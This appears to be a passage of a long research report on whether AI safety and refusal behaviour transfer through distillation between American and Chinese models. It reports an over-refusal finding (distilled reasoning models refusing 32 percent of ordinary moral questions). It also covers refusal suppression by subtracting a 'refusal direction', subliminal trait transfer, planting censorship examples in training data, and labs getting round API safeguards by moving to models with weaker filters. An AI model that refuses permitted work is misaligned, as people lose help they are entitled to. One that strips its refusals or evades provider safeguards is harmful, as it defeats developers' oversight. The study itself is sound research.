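Refusals make up only 2 percent of the full collection, but most of the answers on the one subject where they occur. Deleting them removes the teacher's caution, and the 100 remaining answers also push the student to comply, even if it used to refuse. In the last case, the student probably keeps much of its earlier behaviour, apart from side effects of the other training.

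Real results would be less extreme because real models can tell many of these questions apart and developers stop training before the sum reaches its maximum.

### OpenAI's refusals in a Chinese student

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass an American model's refusals to a Chinese one. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, written to draw out harmful answers. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and two American models on its replies, then tested all three on 3,150 other prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

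| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers only 3.1 percent of the time, but all three students became less safe after training on all its replies. Llama's change was small enough to be chance. About a third of the replies were careful partial answers, for example on controversial history or in a risky role-play. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these taught the students to engage with dangerous requests without teaching them where to stop. When the team kept only the simple refusals, which made up 57 percent of the replies, Qwen and Llama became safer than before training.

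American refusals can therefore make a Chinese model safer, at least when researchers select the blunt ones. But the experiment did not include refusals from another source, such as Qwen itself, so the improvement may not depend on their coming from OpenAI. The student models did not learn o1-mini's more careful judgement, which is closer to what a safety norm would require. Training also lowered Qwen's score on a test of school mathematics from 92 to 87 percent, which gives developers a reason to be cautious about using it.

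### Changes that nobody intended

Distillation can weaken refusals even when every training prompt is harmless. Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones from the same family, using an ordinary collection of instructions. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the students complied with rose from 12 to 40 percent for Llama, 12 to 20 percent for Gemma and 18 to 31 percent for Qwen.

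Those students had trained on text with the usual markers separating the user's turns from the model's. When the team removed the markers from the training text, Qwen's rate barely changed and Gemma's rose by less than 3 points, but Llama's still reached 30 percent.

The teacher accounts for only part of the loss. When the team trained the same students on the collection's own answers, without a teacher, Qwen's rate reached 32 percent, about the same as with one. Llama's reached 22.5 percent and Gemma's 13 percent. Further training of any kind can therefore explain Qwen's loss, but only part of the loss in the other two. So if a Chinese model refuses less after training on a cautious American model's programming answers, it hasn't necessarily learned permissiveness from that model.

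Refusals can also increase by accident. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, whether the conduct in a short scenario was morally wrong. The chat models refused to answer 0.52 percent of the time, while models that had learned to reason by distillation refused 32.00 percent of the time. Models trained with rewards for good reasoning, which does not require a teacher, refused 15.77 percent of the time, so this over-refusal does not have to come from a teacher's refusals.

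The distilled models became less cautious elsewhere. They declined 8 percent of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25 percent for the chat models, and their score on a test of harmful requests fell from 80 to 20 percent. But they protected private information better. When example conversations encouraged disclosure, they leaked personal details in 50 percent of cases instead of 97 percent. A researcher checking whether the models had inherited a refusal convention would therefore get different answers from different tests.

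### Safety transferred on purpose

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) strengthened a model's refusals with only 100 harmful prompts. The teacher was a copy of the student, modified to refuse almost everything. To make it, they measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then added that difference to the copy's activity as it ran. The student then wrote its own replies to the 100 prompts, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusing.

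Across seven safety tests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 4.59 to 1.48 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.26 to 4.06 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, with little change in general ability. The researchers, mostly from institutions in Beijing, made Llama, an American model, safer without using another model as a teacher. Published methods like this one can make models refuse in similar ways even when nothing has passed from one model to another.

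A teacher can also work from written rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave Chinese reasoning models a safety policy with each prompt and saved their reasoning and answers. The teachers were Alibaba's QwQ and several models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The researchers then trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on the prompts, reasoning and answers without the policy, so the students had to learn its rules from the teachers' examples.

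Teachers that gave fewer harmful answers didn't reliably produce safer students. The students' remaining unsafe answers resembled what their original versions would have written. When the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and chose the one least like the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the test. An American student can evidently learn a Chinese teacher's way of reasoning about safety and still keep some of its original unsafe behavior.

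### Subliminal learning

A teacher can sometimes pass on a trait through unrelated text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls, but a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. The sum a + b controls how often the model writes the number 7, and b alone controls how strongly it prefers owls. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also raises a + b, its score for writing 7, to 1.

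A student that starts from the same weights trains to match the teacher's score for 7. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so training raises each to 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now 0.5, although its training data never mentioned them. In a different model, the score for 7 might depend only on *a*. Matching the teacher would then raise *a* to 1 and leave *b*, and the preference for owls, unchanged.

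Real models have billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues' theory rests on the same idea. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory this way: if a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the direction of the teacher's own changes. The theory gives no reason to expect this when the starting weights differ.

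Later experiments mostly confirm that the starting model matters a great deal, though a shared one isn't strictly necessary:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, in either direction.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.
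- *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters. Its answers to unrelated questions improved a student copy of the same Qwen model. They did nothing for a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a student taught by an ordinary Qwen.

Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small research models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training text, the share fell to 19 percent and the median gain to 0.8 points.

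The same team got different results when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities covered the word "bear", so the student's training signal was at least partly related to the trait. Excluding animal names sharply reduced the transfer in the cases the team tested.

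### Why relatives of one model are more exposed

Different companies trained Claude and Qwen from different starting weights. A Chinese developer that collects Claude's answers usually gets only text, so neither condition that favours subliminal learning applies.

Two derivatives of the same Qwen release start from the same weights. If one American company retrains Qwen3-8B to refuse less, and a second trains its own copy of Qwen3-8B on the first company's harmless outputs, the second model may lose some of its refusals too. But both companies already got Alibaba's original refusals with the download, so subliminal learning would mainly pass on whatever the first company had changed. Qwen models of different sizes are less closely related in this sense, because models with different numbers of layers cannot start from the same weights.

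Subliminal learning between Claude and Qwen remains possible. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after the prose was filtered. Developers distil on prose and code far more than on lists of numbers, so the experiments with numbers may understate how much passes between models in practice.

### How much passes

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's weakened tendency to refuse requests passes to a student model. They suppressed the teacher's refusals by reversing the technique used in SafeSteer, subtracting the refusal direction from the model's internal activity. The teacher then answered harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000. They trained one student, an unmodified copy of the same model,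 on those answers, and a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts.

The team tested everyone with 100 harmful requests and calculated

transfer ratio = (student's unsafe rate − control student's) ÷ (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − normal teacher's)

A ratio of 0 means nothing passed, and 1 means the student lost as much safety as the teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's share of unsafe answers rose from 4 to 92 percent. Its student reached 60 percent and the control 6 percent, so the ratio was (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61.

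Llama-2-7B was more resistant, giving unsafe answers only 5 percent of the time even when its teacher gave them 45 percent of the time. Only stronger suppression had much effect, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32. At the higher ratio, 19 percent of the teacher's outputs were garbled, which may have affected the student in other ways.

These are large effects from harmless prompts, but they apply only when the student and teacher are the same model. König and colleagues also did not test a teacher disturbed in a random direction, so some of the loss may come from training on a damaged model's output. The trait passed to the student was a deliberate weakening of refusals in general, and nobody has yet measured such a ratio for a local refusal, like declining to discuss Tiananmen.

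### A Qwen model that calls itself Claude

In July 2026 researchers tested whether a student model can take on its teacher's identity without its opinions. They collected answers from American and Chinese models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to 1,000 everyday questions. They removed exchanges that mentioned a model or an AI company, then trained open models on each teacher's answers. They also trained comparison students on human-written answers to the same kind of questions. They then asked every student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

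Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 0.6 percent of its answers before training, 4.0 percent after training on the human answers, and 40.3 percent after one pass of training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. When asked casually who had made it, the model sometimes named Anthropic and said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than its teacher.

The researchers think students recognise the teacher's style. Claude's style often appears alongside its name in pretraining text, so a student that learns to write like Claude also becomes more likely to use the name. This fits their findings that the effect was stronger in models with more recent training text and that students often named an older, better-known version of the teacher.

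In a test of this idea, another model rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's 66 percentage points remained, so something in the content may matter as well. Some models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, barely reacted to any teacher, perhaps because their developers had trained them firmly on their own names.

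The researchers then asked the Qwen student 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position. The Qwen student and the versions trained on other answers did so significantly more often. The student that learned from Claude called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers about the island, while Claude described Taiwan's status as contested.

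This is evidence against treating a mistaken name as a sign of shared values. Training on a thousand everyday answers was enough to change the name the student gave itself, probably because every answer was in Claude's style. But everyday questions would do little to change the student's answers about Taiwan. Qwen's positions may also be unusually hard to change, since Qwen3, unlike GLM 5.2, kept to official positions even when told that it was another model. The researchers trained only one student per setting, so small differences between students may be due to chance.

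### Did DeepSeek's political refusals pass to its students?

DeepSeek's six distilled models rarely repeated R1's political refusals. When they did, mostly on questions about Tiananmen, they usually wrote some reasoning before refusing. One identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then declined to answer. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few of R1's refusals ended up in the training samples.

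To see how easily such refusals could pass to a student model, they added a few of R1's template-like answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples that worked well for distillation. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture and tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30 added examples, the student refused or gave a stock answer to 191 questions (95.5 percent). With ten examples chosen at random, the rate was 82 percent. When they replaced those ten answers with one fixed sentence of refusal, it rose to 98.5 percent.

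The additions hardly affected the student's scores in mathematics and science, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice them. But the student also became more likely to censor answers about other subjects sensitive in China, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. The 30 examples made up about 3 percent of the mixture. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be more than 23,000 refusals, and the team did not test whether a much smaller share would have the same effect in a set that large.

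The San Francisco company CTGT reported in July 2026 that none of DeepSeek's political behaviour had passed to its students. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), explained the study on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT had used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. It then asked the teacher and students 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a comparable foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

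Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from. According to Semafor, DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while the student answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

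| Experiment | Chinese political answers in the training data | Student's original model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own R1 students | Probably very few | Qwen or Llama | 0.15–0.30% of R1's refusals repeated |
| Taiwan test by Naseh and colleagues | 30 added to 1,000 examples | Qwen | 95.5% of Taiwan questions refused or deflected |
| CTGT | None | GPT-OSS | No measurable change |

The training prompts explain most of the contrast. In the Taiwan test, changing only the number and kind of political examples was enough to produce nearly complete censorship of the subject. CTGT's finance data contained no sensitive Chinese material, so nothing in it directly trained the student to change its answers about China. Several Hacker News readers called the result self-evident for this reason. Another replied that CTGT was testing for subliminal learning, which requires unrelated data.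 That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the headline is broader than the finding.

The student's original model probably matters less here. DeepSeek's students built on Qwen repeated R1's refusals about as rarely as those built on Llama. But none of these students shared starting weights with its teacher, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if they did. CTGT plans to try a student from the Qwen family next. If the teacher is a DeepSeek model, the two still won't share starting weights, but the experiment would test whether a student that already has Chinese political tuning picks up more from its teacher.

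CTGT has an interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, and Gorlla told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship had made such companies hesitate to adopt anything based on Chinese models. CTGT's commercial models do not currently use Chinese ones, but a reassuring result could widen its market. The company has also discussed the findings with American officials. Its interest may have influenced which task it chose and how it advertised the result, but is a weak explanation for the result itself, because the theory of subliminal learning predicts it and CTGT published its questions and code for others to check.

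CTGT also did not test whether DeepSeek's shared refusals, such as those about weapons, had passed to the students. A clearer experiment would train one copy of a Qwen model to refuse a new political subject, then have it teach a second copy using only finance problems. Adding a few of the first copy's political refusals to a third copy's training data would show how much more passes openly than subliminally.

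## Traces of distillation in released models

Outsiders looking for signs of distillation in a released model have to rely on its behaviour and on accusations from the company whose model may have been distilled. There is now fairly good evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' answers on a large scale, but much less evidence of how those answers changed the Chinese models' refusals.

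### The allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

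Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. The totals in the table cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, long software tasks |
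| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording sensitive questions |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, grading, cyberattack skills |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding conversations, grading |

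The seventh company, SenseTime, bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Nearly everything in the last column is a skill, so most of these exchanges probably contained few refusals for a student model to learn.

Outsiders cannot examine the internal records that Anthropic relies on as evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But other American companies report similar activity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, quotes OpenAI telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and got around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said they had increased from the previous year. These companies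 are also competitors, so their reports make Anthropic's claims of distillation more credible but don't confirm its totals.

### The replies

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported the February allegations. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported a more specific claim. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, to make Kimi K3. The sharpest public reply followed in July.

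Randy Xia of Moonshot answered that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* that Xia joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also thought the claim lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

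Xia has a good objection to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't apply to older Claude models. In its September account, Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded customer requests mostly to Claude Opus, and it describes only Z.ai as targeting Fable. Kratsios may therefore have been right about distillation but named the wrong model.

### How much distillation matters

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models in the United States, responded to the February allegations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges were substantial. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for the American model Olmo 3.

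Even so, Lambert did not consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' success. Researchers often find that a teacher model's answers make a student model worse, and fitting them into a training process takes skill. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The model has to make those attempts itself, so a teacher's answers cannot replace them.

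Lambert wrote before Anthropic published the larger numbers. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens by his method, and DeepSeek's 12.1 million would no longer be negligible, but his point about reinforcement learning still holds.

### Asking a model who made it

The simplest way to look for signs that a model was distilled from another is to ask it which company developed it. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer, and five of the 11 named OpenAI. Six of the 11 never gave the right answer, however the researchers asked. Three gave the right answer when the researchers told them which service they were running on. The paper attributes the persistent errors to other companies' outputs in the training data, but those outputs can end up there without anyone intending to distil them.

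In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of distillation by using automatically revised prompts to press models into misidentifying themselves. Before safety tuning and other instruction training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B identified itself as another company's model in about 29 percent of attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in 21 percent. After that training, the rates were 8 percent for Llama and zero for Qwen.

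Lee and colleagues conclude that the untuned models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that the models learned other models' names from web text and used them for themselves until their developers trained them to use their own. If so, the test mostly measures how thorough that training was, and it would miss a distilled model whose developer had trained it well to use its own name.

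When a model calls itself Claude, the answer may also have come from Claude itself, which makes it weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did the same with some requests from people using coding programs.

Forwarding requests to Claude could explain why K3 called itself Claude and stopped doing so three days later, though a new hidden instruction could also explain the change. Researchers can rule out forwarding by running the downloaded weights themselves, but they would still need to rule out that K3 learned the name from web text. Even proof of distillation would not show that the models share values, as the LessWrong experiment with Qwen found.

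Forwarding would also make refusal tests run through a company's own service less reliable, because a researcher trying to measure Kimi's safety tuning could have recorded Claude's refusals instead.

### Comparing answers

Similar answers are another possible sign of distillation. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge rate how similar several models' answers were to GPT-4o's, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

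| Model | Developer's country | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier GPT-4o | United States | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | China | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 4.10 |
| GLM4-Plus | China | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | United States | 4.05 |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 3.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 3.74 |
| Doubao Pro | China | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 3.63 |

Qwen-Max was almost as similar to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o was. But Microsoft's Phi-4 tied with GLM4-Plus, and ByteDance's Doubao was less similar to GPT-4o than Claude was, so the similarity scores do not separate Chinese models from Western ones.

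To check the measure, the team trained a small Qwen model on its test data, and the similarity score rose with each round. Copying can therefore raise the score, but other things might too. For example, two models can both write short numbered explanations because their users like them. The questions also covered mathematics, reasoning and general requests, so a high score is weak evidence that two models refuse the same things.

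### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a more careful method. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how predictable each answer is to the model under suspicion. They then repeat the measurement with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The measure of predictability is loss, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. A teacher's score is

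score = reference model's loss − suspected student's loss

averaged over that teacher's answers. A high score means that the answers became much more predictable between the two versions. The following numbers are invented.

| Possible teacher | Reference model's loss | Suspected student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A is the likelier teacher because the training in question made its answers more predictable to the suspected student by a larger amount than it did B's. A direct comparison after training would pick B, whose answers are more predictable (0.9 against 1.1, where lower is more predictable), but B's answers were already easy to predict before that training, perhaps because B writes plainly. The researchers infer distillation only if the gap between the top two scores, here 0.3, exceeds a threshold and the same teacher ranks first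 on two separate sets of questions.

The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 student models that the researchers trained themselves. It also identified DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven released models, including the six that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1.

These results are impressive, but the method has a serious limitation for testing the allegations about Claude. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, the method never picked R1. Claude now shows users summaries of its reasoning, so outsiders lack the text the method relies on most. Anthropic says Chinese companies found ways to extract the full reasoning, which would let them train on text that outside investigators don't have.

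The method can also produce false accusations. In one test, Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any students of a particular teacher, then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method should have identified no teacher, but in 5 of 19 cases it identified another model as the teacher. It also assumes a single teacher, whereas a company may use several, or have one model rewrite another's answers.

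Applied to models of unknown origin, the method gave these results:

- For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the strongest match was DeepSeek's R1. R1 came out between QwQ's preview version and its final release, so the dates fit.
- For R1, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also showed a strong preference for o1's unusual typographical characters, a habit that students in the experiments had picked up from o1.
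- For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest.

The last result would suggest influence from China to the United States, but it is the least reliable. GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version, so the researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older model, instead. R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS may also resemble each other because all three learned from o1. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

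R1's unusual characters are the kind of peculiarity that points to transfer, but they are only typographical. The researchers used mathematics and reasoning questions to look for teacher models, and did not test whether a student model had also learned its teacher's refusals.

### Kimi K3 and the missing attacks

Kimi K3 may have inherited a restriction in a less obvious way. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. Its safeguards blocked none of the offensive tasks they gave it, but it did not do very well on the hardest ones.

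The most serious result on ExploitBench's 41 browser tasks is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test simulated a company's network, which a model had to break into in 32 steps.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
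| Average network steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so customers using the public versions would have been blocked more often.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. A model trained on them could learn to program well without learning to build exploits.

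If this is right, an American restriction affected a Chinese model without either company intending it. Asked to attack a browser, K3 would try and fail rather than refuse, because its training had not covered how to do it. Moonshot would not have adopted a norm, and might not know about the gap. The gap would also be easy to close, since a developer could train K3 on attacks from another source without first overcoming a trained tendency to refuse.

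This differs from deliberately leaving such material out, as Moonshot later did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A missing skill is evidence of a norm only if a developer chose to leave it out.

### Is there really a hole in the training data?

Evidence from Anthropic supports part of The Decoder's explanation. The company reports that Z.ai tried to collect Fable's cyber skills and eventually gave up because the safeguards interfered. A filter can therefore stop a competitor from collecting a skill. But Z.ai's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those safeguards weaker, so a developer that wants attack data can get it elsewhere. Moonshot also sent most of its forwarded requests to Opus, so it may have met weaker restrictions than Fable's.

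A general lag behind closed models explains K3's results more simply than a special gap in its data. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and K3 fits that pattern. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that open models can look strong on familiar tests but apply their skills less well to new problems, which would hurt most on the hardest exploits.

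The choice of American models may also have widened the gap. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) identified them as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it gave the public no access to Mythos Preview and saw no attempts to distil it. If the commenter is right, K3 was compared partly with a model whose skills Moonshot could not have copied, with or without a cyber filter.

The test may have underestimated K3 too. Another commenter suspected that K3, which uses many tokens to reason, reached the 100-million-token limit in the network simulation. UK AISI says its methods probably underestimate open models slightly. But a slight underestimate would not explain zero successes against 20, and the token limit may not have affected ExploitBench.

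Anthropic found that distilling general reasoning can help a model gain dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Filtering out those subjects might therefore delay the abilities without preventing them. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, so its size is unknown.

Biology also offers a rough check. American filters block many questions about dangerous biology, so a model distilled from Claude should be weak there as well. Yet Yong and colleagues found Kimi K2.5 about as capable as leading American models in subjects useful for both medicine and weapons. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because K2.5 is an earlier model and could have learned biology from textbooks. Building a working exploit takes more practice, and Lambert's point about reinforcement learning suggests that American companies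 may simply have given their models more attempts at such tasks.

The general lag therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, though missing data may also contribute. To distinguish the two, researchers could give K3 equally difficult repair and attack problems in the same browser engine. A general lag should lower K3's scores about equally on both, while missing attack data should lower them much more on the attacks. Researchers would also need to test a model whose developer had not used Claude's answers, in case attacks are harder for every model to learn. GLM-5.2 would not work for this, because Anthropic accuses its developer of distillation too.

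### Did any safety behaviour cross?

Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. By September it said flatly that the safeguards do not transfer. The September claim is true of Anthropic's filters but too strong for refusals that Claude writes itself. Zhang and colleagues made a Qwen model safer by training it on OpenAI's refusals, so whether refusals transfer depends on which answers a developer collects and keeps.

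Forwarded conversations may have changed what developers collect. In February the companies mostly sent Claude prompts designed to extract particular skills. By summer, according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also saving Claude's answers to real customers, whose requests varied widely. One customer wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and others were building a police system that tracked people's movements. If Claude refused any such requests, its refusals could have ended up in Chinese training data. Anthropic does not say whether Claude refused, or whether the companies kept its answers to these requests.

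While the forwarding lasted, customers of the Chinese brand got the safety behaviour of an American model. That behaviour came from Anthropic's servers, so it would have disappeared as soon as the forwarding stopped.

Safety norms could also spread through grading. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude to judge its models' answers and choose training data. If Claude preferred cautious answers, Z.ai's models could have become more cautious without copying any of Claude's refusals. But Claude may have graded the answers only for correctness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them on safety, so at least in that model, any American influence on safety has been weak.

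There is good field evidence that distillation transfers skills, suggestive evidence that it transfers habits of style, and very little that it transfers safety behaviour. K3 refuses most openly dangerous requests, but so do models with many different training histories. No one has yet found a refusal peculiar to Claude or GPT in a Chinese model's weights and traced it to answers collected from either model.

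According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. This is the nearest thing to a transferred refusal, but Lambert considered it a minor experiment, and it is not known whether DeepSeek used the results. If it did, its models may now use an American model's wording to follow China's rules about which political subjects to avoid.

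## What companies do with a foreign model before they use it

A company that downloads a Chinese model also gets the refusals in its weights. CTGT found that distillation did not carry over DeepSeek's political behaviour, but these companies start from the original weights, so that finding doesn't apply to them. They can still test the model, retrain it or add their own filters before customers see it. Those choices show whether a company accepts the original developer's restrictions as rules, treats them as faults to fix, or doesn't think about them at all.

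### What the House committees wanted to know

The joint report that two House committees published on 20 November 2026 examines three adopters: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere. According to IANS, all three gave the committees documents and briefed committee staff. The House Committee on Homeland Security lists internal evaluation records among the material it reviewed, so at least some of the companies evaluated the models.

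Refusals were a secondary concern for the committees. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says they focused on the Chinese models' origin, data and training, their possible distillation from American models, and how companies acquire the Chinese models. The committees also asked whether American developers offer a good enough alternative. Both chairmen want a national programme to build an alternative, and evidence that Chinese models are risky supports their case.

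In an April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee warned that American developers "may be unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls". They also complained that Chinese models refuse too little, citing a test by the technology company Cisco in which every attack on DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. They therefore object both to China's local refusals and to the weakness of the shared ones.

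The letter then made eight requests for information. It asked whether anybody had audited the weights for hidden flaws or deliberately weakened safeguards, and it requested any internal comparison with non-Chinese models, including on safety. It did not ask directly whether Airbnb had checked what its Qwen models refuse to discuss, although censorship was the first danger it described.

Retraining can change how a model behaves, so the chairmen overgeneralize in the November report when they claim that a renamed model passes into other products "carrying the original model's training and behavior". How much of the original behavior remains has to be measured for each derivative.

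### Airbnb: a narrow job

One of Airbnb's customised Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb retrained for the purpose, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

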